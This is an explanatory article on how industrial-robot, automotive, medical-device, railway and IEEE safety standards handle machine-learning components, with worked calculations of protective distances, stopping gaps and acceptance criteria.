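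This holds only if the values in the formula are upper limits. At 2 metres per second with the same braking force, the arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop, and the protective distance grows to 3.69 metres. A planner that learned to move faster would make the 2.35-metre distance unsafe, even with the scanner unchanged. Using the arm's current speed would also be unsafe, because the planner could command a sudden acceleration during the 0.1 seconds before the brakes act. The integrator should therefore use the highest speed that the monitored-speed function allows. That function must be conventional or at least reach PL d by itself.

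Stopping time also varies with the load and the arm's posture. A fully extended arm carrying a heavy door is harder to stop than a folded, empty one, and a learned planner may use postures that no programmer would choose. Part 1 has a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and optional safety functions that keep both below set limits. With a learned planner, the integrator needs those functions or a calculation based on the worst posture the arm can physically reach.

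The same formula can be used to reduce lost production. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second when someone approaches, it can stop in 0.1 seconds, so the worker can come within 1.61 metres before the arm has to stop.

A learned planner may still trigger many more stops than a programmed one. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, studied this trade-off for the manufacturer Hitachi. In its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), a simulated arm learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The training method did not guarantee safety, so the researchers surrounded the planner with protective, monitoring and checking measures, following the architectures in TR 5469. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further. But the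 measures sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS judged the loss of productivity acceptable. Its summary gives no figures for either effect, and the tests were all simulated, so the results support the approach but do not prove that it reaches PL d.

### When the sensor is learned too

Suppose the factory replaces the scanner with cameras and a learned person detector. The formula can account for some of the consequences. If the detector analyses ten pictures per second and, to avoid false alarms, reports a person only after three consecutive detections, this could add 0.3 seconds to the reaction time. The worker and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so the protective distance grows by 0.78 metres, to 3.13 metres. If the detector's estimate of the worker's position can also be off by up to 0.3 metres instead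 of 0.1, the total becomes 3.33 metres. An overhead camera may allow a smaller value for *C*, which would offset part of the increase.

An engineer can measure delay and position error and allow for them with extra floor space, but this may not work when the detector misses a person. The formula starts from the moment the person crosses the limit and assumes that the sensor then responds within *T*ᵣ. If the detector never recognises a worker crouching behind reflective film, *T*ᵣ has no upper limit and no distance is large enough. Misses in single pictures would be tolerable, since each adds about a tenth of a second, or 0.26 metres. But if the network misses a worker in one picture because of their unusual appearance, it will probably miss them in the next thirty.

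The requirements for PL d leave this open. Two cameras with two processors, each running a copy of the same network, could satisfy Category 3's single-fault rule in hardware, yet both would miss the same worker. An assessor could object that the two channels share a cause of failure. ISO 13849-1 tells designers to guard against such causes, but its methods for doing so were meant for things like heat, voltage and contamination. The alternative is to show fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, but as with a SIL target in IEC 61508, it is unclear whether the network's misses count as dangerous failures.

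A learned sensor therefore needs the kind of evidence that the joint group behind TS 22440 is trying to define. IET reports that speakers at a European robotics conference in 2026 presented the group's approach as a lifecycle of fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment and monitoring in use. ISO 10218 does not refer integrators to TS 22440, so for now they have to find it themselves or hope that their assessor accepts an alternative.

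### Hazards that remain after the stop

So far, the safe state has been a stopped arm. A learned planner can also create hazards that stopping the arm does not remove and may make worse.

One is a dropped load. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared puts a sideways force of 50 newtons on a 20 kg door, on top of its weight. A planner trained in simulation without protective stops might learn to grip the door near a corner to save time, but not learn that this grip fails in a protective stop. If the door slips out at 1.5 metres above the floor while moving at 1 metre per second, it falls for about 0.55 seconds and lands 0.55 metres further on. In the worst case the formula leaves 1.25 metres between the stopped arm and the worker, so a metre-long door that topples after landing could hit the worker.

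Part 2 has requirements for grippers and other end-effectors, including their safety functions. An integrator can also choose a gripper that keeps holding without power and test the weakest grip the planner might use, but it is hard to know which grip is weakest. A programmed task may have only one grip to test, while a learned task requires the integrator to restrict the choice of grips by conventional means or test a wide range of them.

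A tool's path can be dangerous in a similar way. A stopped welding torch is still hot, and a stopped laser may still be on and pointing at somebody. An arm that has pinned a worker against the door rack keeps the worker pinned when it stops, which is why both parts have clauses on moving a robot without drive power. For a programmed path, the integrator can follow the route and check the clearances. ISO 13854, which Part 2 cites, gives 0.5 metres as the gap needed to avoid crushing a person's body. A learned planner might move the arm close to any surface within reach, so the integrator has to keep that gap around the whole space the limiting functions allow. This is safe, but the cell takes up more of the factory.

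In all these cases the integrator can design for the worst movement the conventional limits permit instead of trying to predict the planner. The resulting system takes more space, runs more slowly or costs more, and the planner loses some of its flexibility. This approach also requires a safe state to fall back on.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

A two-legged robot has no such state while it is standing. If a 1.7-metre robot loses power and topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. That is 28 times the speed limit for a Class I robot. A real robot would probably crumple and fall more slowly, but it could still injure anyone beside it.

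The integrator could add the robot's height to the protective distance, but that would raise it from 2.35 metres to about 4 and defeat the purpose of a machine meant to work among people. Alternatively, the robot could kneel before switching off. If that takes 1.5 seconds, a worker can walk 2.56 metres before it is finished, compared with 0.8 metres for the arm. The robot also has to keep its balance while it kneels, so the balance controller becomes part of the safety function. Developers often train such controllers by trial and error. ISO 10218 leaves learned motion alone and relies on a separate stop, an approach that no longer works when the stop depends on learned motion. In TR 5469's terms, the controller would be at usage level A1.

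Part 2 of ISO 10218 applies to arms on mobile platforms but excludes the hazards of the platforms' mobility, so it may cover a humanoid's arms but not its legs. In the proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that the driverless truck standard excludes balancing robots and that the service robot standard doesn't cover factories. The IEEE (2025) also found that most robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines.

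The new standard is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. The project had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, and the timetable would mean publication around mid-2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, a journalist's summary, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months of October 2026. That would be by April 2028, a few months before the standard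 is published.

The draft's scope excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid steered remotely for a whole shift would be outside the standard, even though it could fall just as hard. The draft also covers only the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into a workplace, which integrators will consult for safe distances. The published scope does not mention learning, so it is unclear whether the committee will set requirements for trained balance controllers or only for how the robot must behave when it stops.

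ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, shops and other places open to the public. The current edition is for "personal care robots". A revision that widens the title to service robots had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO's list of robotics projects. Keeping a protective distance is hard in those places, because a household robot cannot stop every time a child comes within two metres. It has to rely more on low speed, limited force and recognising people, and many designs use machine learning to recognise people. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found a trend towards using several kinds of sensor at once to avoid collisions. The review also found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

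The robotics committee has one project that clearly bears on training, which ISO lists as a working draft called "Humanoid robot datasets". Its first part will set general requirements. ISO does not label it a safety standard, but if a trained controller has to keep a robot upright during a protective stop, its training data will matter as much to safety as the brakes do on a fixed arm.

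## How do committees for cars, medical devices and railways word it?

The car committee gives a learned component's misses their own category and expects developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The medical device committee treats misses as one more risk in a process that manufacturers already follow. The railway committee is keeping its restrictive provisions on machine learning and clarifying where they don't apply.

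### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults, such as a processor that overheats and stops sending brake commands. It assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. But a camera system can work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues pointed out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that ISO 26262 cannot account for a component's inability to understand its surroundings.

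ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022). An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as a camera's range. It can cause harm only when a "triggering condition" activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

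ISO acknowledges that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. So while IEC 61508 lets developers leave systematic failures unmeasured, ISO 21448 has them set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then choose validation targets to show that the car meets it. ISO's examples are one accident per "X km" and no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of "Y" hours, where the developer has to supply X and Y.

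Developers evaluate known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They also need an equivalent of the robot arm's protective stop, because just stopping a car in a motorway lane is unsafe. ISO uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a state that reduces the risk when the car cannot complete its trip, which might mean parking on the hard shoulder.

### Detecting pedestrians at night

ISO 21448 applies to complex sensing systems whether or not they learn. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds detail for AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which can contain requirements but needs less agreement than an International Standard. The committee explains that the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for it to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk. The document concentrates instead on how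 developers can build a safety argument for each project.

Suppose a carmaker wants an automated car to detect pedestrians at night. This example uses invented numbers but follows the steps in the two documents.

The hazard analysis comes first and falls outside the scope of PAS 8800. The engineers identify the hazard of hitting a pedestrian on an unlit road and set an acceptance criterion of one such collision in 10 million kilometres. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path in the dark once every 10,000 kilometres, this will happen 1,000 times in 10 million kilometres. The detector can therefore miss one pedestrian in 1,000, assuming every miss causes a collision and nothing else does.

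The engineers then write safety requirements for the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what ISO recommends deriving them from, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs, and any insufficiencies that come to light in operation. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to detect someone and start braking, and then slows at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

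13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

to stop. A requirement might therefore read "on an unlit road with dipped headlights, the system shall detect a pedestrian at least 23 metres ahead in 999 of 1,000 encounters". This counts encounters, whereas machine learning developers often count errors per picture, so they would have to convert their usual test results.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes one way to formalise such a requirement, an "assume-guarantee contract". The developer guarantees the detection rate as long as the inputs meet stated assumptions, such as a clean windscreen. The paper also mentions deriving requirements from changes to a picture that do not affect human vision. For example, the carmaker could darken its test pictures step by step and require the detector to keep finding pedestrians for as long as people can.

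If the detector cannot meet its requirement, the carmaker can revise the requirement. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, notes that developers following PAS 8800 may need to do this. At 80 km/h the car needs about 52 metres to stop. If the detector is reliable only up to 40 metres, the carmaker could keep the same acceptance criterion but limit the car to 68 km/h on unlit roads, which reduces the stopping distance to 39 metres.

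PAS 8800 gives the data their own life cycle, from a safety analysis of the dataset through requirements, design and verification to maintenance. People who label night pictures may overlook the same pedestrians as the detector, so the test would count a miss as a correct answer. The carmaker could require a thermal camera to record every scene as well, so that the labellers know where people were. It could also set minimum numbers of pictures with dark clothing, wet roads, umbrellas and wheelchairs.

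All this evidence goes into an assurance argument, whose main claim might be that the risk of hitting a pedestrian at night is acceptably low. Developers start building the argument before they collect data, which helps them notice missing evidence while they can still do something about it. ISO provides for both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. The carmaker can measure a detection rate of 99.9%, but has to rely partly on judgement to claim that its test pictures resemble the roads where people will drive the car.

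After release, the carmaker collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the argument. Suppose electric scooters become popular. Their riders stand upright like pedestrians but move at 20 km/h, and the training data contain very few of them. The carmaker would retrain the detector, validate it again and get it re-approved before sending it to cars. Discovering the problem could be harder than fixing it, because a car that fails to detect a person has no detection to report. The carmaker would need other evidence, such as radar recordings or cases where the person in the driving seat suddenly braked.

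### What the car documents leave open

The weakest step in this example is the calculation that allows one miss in 1,000. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, where the car drives itself but the user must be ready to take over. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. If pedestrians step out every 1,000 kilometres instead of every 10,000, the detector can miss only one in 10,000.

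The documents are less suited to large language models than to pedestrian detectors. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles, including the risk that a slow model delays a steering command, and finds the solutions in both PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. It also raises the question of what a company should be responsible for when it deploys someone else's model, whose internals it cannot inspect.

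ISO 26262 still applies to the rest of the car's electronics and conventional software. PAS 8800 adapts it for the AI system and includes an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which Salay and colleagues studied in 2017. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL expected the next edition to adapt the software part to machine learning and to come out in 2027. That date looks optimistic, since at least one part was still a working draft in March 2026. The new edition's draft scope exempts systems already under development when it is published, so cars designed under the current edition will be on the road for many years.

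ISO may replace PAS 8800 with a full International Standard. It marked the PAS for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it, and has abandoned plans for a new version as a two-part PAS. In October it registered two parts of the International Standard instead. ISO 8800-1 will define terms and concepts, and ISO 8800-2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will cover machine learning. Work on two Technical Reports began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could give carmakers useful thresholds, but they would not be binding.

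### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical device manufacturers already follow ISO 14971, the general standard for managing product risks. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and manufacturers have to show that a device's benefits outweigh the overall remaining risk. The standard covers hazards in normal use as well as from faults, so the committee did not need a separate category for a model that works as designed but gives a wrong answer.

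ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, explains how to apply this process to machine learning. It gives only guidance, and its final draft states that it neither provides a new process nor expands the requirements of ISO 14971 (ISO, 2026). *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, describes a table of hazards as the specification's most valuable content. The table's 15 rows include poor data, bias and overtrust.

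For example, a manufacturer of software that looks for bleeding on brain scans might accept some missed bleeds, even though one could be fatal, if the software speeds up treatment for other patients and a doctor still reads every scan. That reasoning is undermined if doctors trust the software too much. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management*, a software vendor's guide to an earlier American report on the subject, warns that people with a heavy workload are more likely to trust an application without double-checking it. The manufacturer therefore has to consider how doctors will use the software when they are busy.

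ISO advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the device before they train the model, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria. For example, a manufacturer that expected its device to find 95% of bleeds may be tempted to lower the criterion to 90% if the device finds only 91%.

The specification deals with change more openly than TR 5469, whose table allows learning during operation only where the AI cannot affect a safety function. NSF notes that it distinguishes three options after release: improving the underlying concept, retraining the model, and continuous learning. Where monitoring matters for safety, NSF expects the manufacturer's risk management plan to state

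- what triggers retraining
- when to go back to an earlier version
- how often to check for drift
- how to keep track of versions of the device, the model, and the training and test data.

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the share of bleeds the software detects falls from 95% to 90%. The plan might require retraining when the rate drops below 92%, and allow the new version to be released only if it detects at least 95% of bleeds on scans from both scanners. The manufacturer has to choose these figures. NSF complains that the specification mentions drift thresholds and sample sizes but does not develop them.

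Continuous learning is harder to control. If a model updates itself after every patient, no single version is used on enough patients to measure its error rate. The manufacturer can only monitor a series of slightly different models and return to an earlier one if performance drops. The American report, as Greenlight Guru describes it, suggested continuous validation with this kind of fallback.

The regulator decides whether a changed model needs new approval. Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* describes the "predetermined change control plan", which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2019. The manufacturer describes its planned changes in advance, and the FDA approves them with the product. The FDA then does not expect a new submission when the manufacturer makes those changes. For instance, the manufacturer of the brain-scan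 software could get advance approval to retrain it on data from new scanners, but would probably need a separate approval to add tumour detection.

The committee changed the wording on human oversight between two ballots. In the draft of August 2025, ISO (2025) stated that devices could act without direct user action, "but only with human oversight". In the 2026 draft, human oversight is "critical for their safe application", which stresses its importance but no longer makes it a condition. The scope also changed. The summary of the first draft did not exclude large language models, but the published document does not apply to devices that use them or other generative AI. NSF calls this exclusion self-contradictory because such models fit the document's own definition of machine learning. A manufacturer that uses a language model only to sort reports into "urgent" and "not urgent" has to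 decide for itself whether the guidance applies.

### Railways and their tools

In April 2026, CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*), with comments due by 26 June. It plans to publish the amendment in April 2027. The amendment would keep the row on AI and machine learning in the standard's table of architecture techniques and add no new technical requirements. According to the project description, standards for AI in railways are still too immature for CENELEC to adopt "less restrictive provisions".

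An expanded annex gives the technical reasons. It lists four problems that CENELEC is not yet confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying the trained software, whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that the software has learned the correct function
- dealing with adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer) and with models that learn correlations instead of causes.

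CENELEC describes part of what a developer would have to do to use machine learning for a function with a SIL. The code for the model and for the training algorithm would have to follow the standard like any other software, and the trained weights would need additional techniques. CENELEC's view comes close to TR 5469's Class III, for which no adequate methods exist, although SC 42 put a pedestrian detector for cars in Class II.

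The draft is more permissive about development tools. It states that the table is for the architecture of software that runs in the railway system, and is "not directly applicable to support tools" or to the production of source code. The AI row would therefore not prevent a signalling company from using a language model to help write code. The company would still have to follow the standard's rules for tools and verify the code as usual.

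For tools that rely on changing models or cloud services, CENELEC also recommends that developers consider how to reproduce results in the long term, perhaps by keeping local copies, and record the versions of models, data and services. This matters more for railways than for most software because signalling equipment can stay in use for decades. If a company generates code with a cloud model in 2027 and discovers a fault in 2040, the provider will probably have withdrawn the model. The company could identify the model from its version records, but could run it again only if it had kept a copy, which many providers do not allow.

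### Why the documents differ

| | Cars: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Medical devices: ISO/TS 24971-2 | Railways: EN 50716 with the draft amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | A fault, or performance too poor for the situation | Anything that leads to an unacceptable risk, with or without a fault | Mainly software that does not meet its specified requirements |
| Can the system learn in operation? | PAS 8800 describes retraining, followed by new validation and approval | Yes, through planned retraining or continuous learning | The amendment adds no route for this in safety functions |
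| Is there a numerical target? | The developer sets one where appropriate | The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria before training | Functions have SILs, but there is no error rate for trained models |
| What evidence do developers need? | An assurance argument, with test and field data | A risk management file, with a plan for monitoring and changes | Requirements traced to code, with verification to suit the SIL |
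| Does the text bind? | It contains requirements, which a contract or law can make binding | It is guidance, but the requirements of ISO 14971 still apply | The standard contains requirements, and the amendment adds only guidance |

Much of the difference comes from where people use the products. An automated car has no simple equivalent of a light curtain, so ISO's car committee could not exclude learned components without also excluding automated cars. It is also hard to set one error rate for every car because roads vary so much. A reasonable rate for a motorway may be far too lenient for a street outside a school.

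The medical committee could leave more to others because regulators already review many devices before doctors use them. ISO 14971 is also well established, so manufacturers can easily adopt guidance that follows its clauses. Continuous learning is easier to justify in a medical device than in a machine whose only function is to stop, because patients can benefit directly from a device even if it is sometimes wrong.

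Railways traditionally prove a system's safety to an authority before it enters service. They also control their own tracks and can detect trains by conventional means, such as electrical circuits in the rails, which do not have to recognise anything. They therefore lose fairly little by restricting machine learning, as did factories with fenced machines. This reasoning is weaker for driverless trains on open lines, which may have to detect a person on the track much as a car does. If operators want such trains, CENELEC will face the same problem as the car committee, which a purely editorial amendment will not solve.

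### Selling one detector to three industries

Suppose a supplier wants to sell the same camera and person detector to a carmaker, a train builder and a manufacturer of mobile X-ray machines that must stop before hitting patients. Some of the safety evidence, such as failure rates for the camera hardware, will serve all three customers. The committees' documents conflict on several other points.

One question is whether the supplier can change a requirement after testing. If the detector's range at night turns out to be 40 metres instead of the required 52, PAS 8800 lets the carmaker accept the shorter range and reduce the car's speed. A reviewer of the X-ray machine might see the same kind of change as an attempt to fit the acceptance criteria to the results. The supplier can reduce this concern by recording the original criterion, the failed test and the compensating measure, and then testing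 the revised design on new data.

Updates also cause conflict. The X-ray manufacturer may have advance approval to retrain the detector every six months, whereas the carmaker has to re-evaluate its assurance argument after each update and the train builder may want to keep the same version for 20 years. The supplier will probably maintain separate versions. A dangerous weakness in one version may also exist in the others, but each industry will need a different procedure and a different amount of time to fix it.

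The most serious conflict concerns the train. A complete PAS 8800 assurance argument might convince the carmaker's assessor that the detector is safe enough. The railway assessor could accept every test result in it and still object that, according to CENELEC's annex, nobody can yet be confident of verifying trained software. More test pictures would not answer that objection. The supplier could offer the detector as an aid to a human driver, outside the safety function, or add a conventional sensor that carries the full SIL. Either way, the train builder would be paying for a detector it could not rely on for safety.

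## What has the IEEE written?

The IEEE has standards on how autonomous systems should fail, what they should disclose, and what an automated car should assume about other road users. A guide on verifying autonomous systems is nearly finished. Only the standard on road users leads directly to a numerical limit that can be applied to a learned component, and the developer chooses that limit.

### Who votes

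In the IEEE, individuals or organisations vote, depending on the project, whereas national bodies vote in ISO and IEC. Anyone with an interest can join an individual project and vote on their own behalf. In an entity project, each company, university or agency has one vote.

A separate ballot group votes on the finished draft. Each member declares an interest category, such as producer, user or government, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of those ballots may be abstentions, and 75% of the remaining votes must be in favour. In a group of 80, for example, at least 60 people must return a ballot, and if exactly 60 do and six of them abstain, the draft needs 41 approvals from the other 54. The working group must also answer the comments and show unresolved objections to the voters before the IEEE's standards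 board gives final approval.

The approval threshold is therefore close to ISO's, where a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. The bigger difference is that members of an IEEE ballot group don't have to consult the relevant interests in their country before voting.

The IEEE also has three kinds of document. Standards contain requirements, recommended practices contain advice, and guides describe options.

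| Document | Status | What the developer produces | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7009, fail-safe design | Standard, published in 2024 | Mechanisms that make a failing system safe | Limits behaviour |
| IEEE P2817, verification | Draft guide | A verification process and its results | Evidence, as advice only |
| IEEE 2846, assumptions about road users | Standard, published in 2022 | Assumptions for each driving scenario, with values | Evidence, which can then limit behaviour |
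| IEEE 7001, transparency | Standard, approved in 2021 | Information for users, certifiers and investigators | Disclosure |

### Failing safely

The 2017 project request for IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, listed procedures for certifying how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong", and instructions for improving a system that did badly. Assessors could have used such a scale much as they use SILs. The scope that IEEE (2024) published keeps the sentences before and after this passage but drops the scale, though the 45-page standard may still contain something like it.

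In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace introduces the literature behind the standard, which he describes as a "requirement-based framework". Wallace, who chairs the working group, has released a list of 505 sources, most of them systematic reviews. He warns that a source's presence on the list does not mean it influenced the standard, so readers cannot use the list to find the evidence for a particular clause.

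The 2017 request was mainly about systems that keep operating after a malfunction, and it called for clear criteria for ending such operations safely. This suits a robot arm with a broken sensor. It helps less with a person detector that misses a crouching worker, because there is no malfunction to trigger the fail-safe mechanism. A follow-on project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, applies better to such cases because it covers interventions when a system in use shows "anomalous behavior", whatever the cause. But a person or another system still has to detect the anomaly, which is hard when the detector gives a wrong result with high confidence.

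### Verifying an autonomous system

The guide on verification, P2817, is still a draft, as the "P" indicates. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that the guide was nearing completion after six years. *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems* (Arab, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) said publication was expected in 2026 and explained why such systems are hard to verify fully.

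According to IEEE, the guide helps users define their own verification process for components and the whole system. It covers writing specifications, connecting verification to fault management and to monitors that run during operation, and providing evidence to certifiers. An earlier statement of purpose, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, explicitly included learning components and the verification of their training data. The current scope doesn't mention either, though the guide itself may still cover them.

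Users are supposed to fit the process to their "needs and available resources". Under IEC 61508, by contrast, the expected rigour rises with the SIL, regardless of the developer's budget. Flexibility makes sense for a university laboratory that would otherwise do very little verification. In a factory, a small budget doesn't justify failing to detect more workers, so an assessor would need to ask what the developer left out and why.

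Developers who use several methods also have to combine the results. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes a simulated warehouse where a monitor checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator. A developer might add a mathematical proof about the robot's controller and some physical tests. According to the report, how to combine such different results into one defensible argument is an open question, as is whether they concern the same property.

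### How far behind the next car?

IEEE 2846 is about the assumptions an automated car makes about other road users. The car has to predict what they might do, but it cannot prepare for everything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that driving becomes impossible for anyone who must allow for the extreme worst case, so drivers make reasonable assumptions.

The standard sets out a minimum set of assumptions that, in IEEE's words, "shall be considered" when developers build safety-related models for automated driving. Each assumption is a bound on a road user's movement, such as the highest speed or hardest braking to expect. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the method to four scenarios. The scenario of a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk needed nine bounds,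 including one on how quickly the person can turn, while that of a car following another needed only the maximum braking of the car in front.

That one bound is enough to fix a safe gap. The 2017 paper introduced a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a rule for following distance. When both cars travel at the same speed *v*, the minimum gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*)

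Here ρ is the time the automated car takes to respond, *a* is its maximum possible acceleration during that time, and *b* is the braking it can always achieve. *B* is the assumed maximum braking of the car in front. The first three terms give the distance the automated car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the other car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The automated car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then, and brakes at 6. It needs

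13.9 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 14.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 25.7 metres

to stop. The gap then depends on *B*.

| Assumed braking of the car in front (m/s²) | Its stopping distance (m) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 16.0 |

As with the protective distance around a robot arm, the formula is the same for any learned planner, but it relies on sensors to detect the other vehicle. A conventional supervision function can calculate the gap many times a second and brake whenever the car gets too close. It also has to enforce the limit on acceleration, because the gap will be too short if the planner accelerates harder than that during the half second.

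*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that the guarantee also depends on the other vehicles acting responsibly. If the car in front brakes harder than *B*, the safety proof no longer applies.

### Who chooses the number?

IEEE 2846 leaves the values of its assumptions open. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard is limited to a minimum set of assumptions, which regulators or manufacturers need to refine. A manufacturer could "consider" the braking of the car in front and still pick a very lenient value for it.

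Certad and colleagues show how easily this could happen by accident. They used almost three hours of drone video from a German university campus with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and took the largest value for each kind of movement as the bound. Among 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking was about 2 metres per second squared. With that value for *B*, the automated car in the example would need a gap of only about 1 metre. (This figure comes from tracking both cars as they brake, because the formula compares only where they stop and gives a negative number here.) If the car in front then made an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, the automated car would hit it before its own brakes came on.

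The paper offers its values to designers who are setting safety limits, but three hours of ordinary traffic may not contain an emergency stop. It quotes a definition of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The method starts from this definition, and an emergency stop clearly meets it, so a bound of 2 metres per second squared does not cover all reasonably foreseeable behaviour.

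The IEEE has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on choosing values. It is advisory, and the IEEE working group warns that complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. An amendment to IEEE 2846, approved in 2025, extends the standard to more scenarios and road users. Somebody still has to decide how cautious the car should be, but an assessor can see the chosen value and dispute it. This is much harder when the assumption is hidden in a network's weights.

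### What transparency adds

IEEE 7001 defines measurable levels of transparency for several groups, including safety certifiers and accident investigators. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), developers can use the standard to assess an existing system or to specify the transparency they want before building one.

The factory might require the robot cell to record the camera pictures and the detector's output for the 30 seconds before every stop or collision. After an accident, investigators could tell whether the detector missed the worker or the stop signal arrived late. They could also add pictures of missed workers to the test data. But a detector that misses one kneeling worker in ten could still get a high rating if its misses are recorded very well. The standard supports a safety argument only when somebody uses the disclosed information to judge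 or improve the system.

### Gaps in standards for humanoid robots

In June 2024 the IEEE's robotics society started a study group to prepare for standards on humanoid robots, but not to write them. The group's chair, Aaron Prather, said in ANSI's *IEEE announces study group to focus on humanoid robots standards needs* (2024) that standards organisations used to wait until a robot was on the market, but that humanoids were developing too quickly for this.

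The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) identifies gaps in three areas, one of which is classification. Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*, a trade-press summary, describes a proposed system with several layers, based on a robot's physical capabilities, behaviour and intended use. The system would also account for task complexity and how closely the robot works with people. The same machine could then face different requirements when it stacks boxes behind a fence and when it hands tools to a worker.

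The gap in stability is more urgent, given how easily a humanoid can fall. The group wants new test methods and measures of stability that work in real time, such as tracking the robot's centre of mass. These measures need the centre of mass's velocity as well as its position. A robot standing still with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor and 5 centimetres behind its toes is balanced. But if its centre of mass is moving forward at 0.5 metres per second, a simple pendulum model shows that the robot has to put its foot about 15 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass to come to rest. That is 10 centimetres beyond its toes, so it must step or fall. A laboratory could push different robots and compare how well they recover, whether or not their balance controllers are learned.

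The group asks for guidance on human interaction that existing rules for industrial robots don't provide. *Humanoid study group launches survey on human-robot interaction* (Oitzman, 2024) mentions one of the practical problems, how to shut a humanoid down safely after an error or in an emergency.

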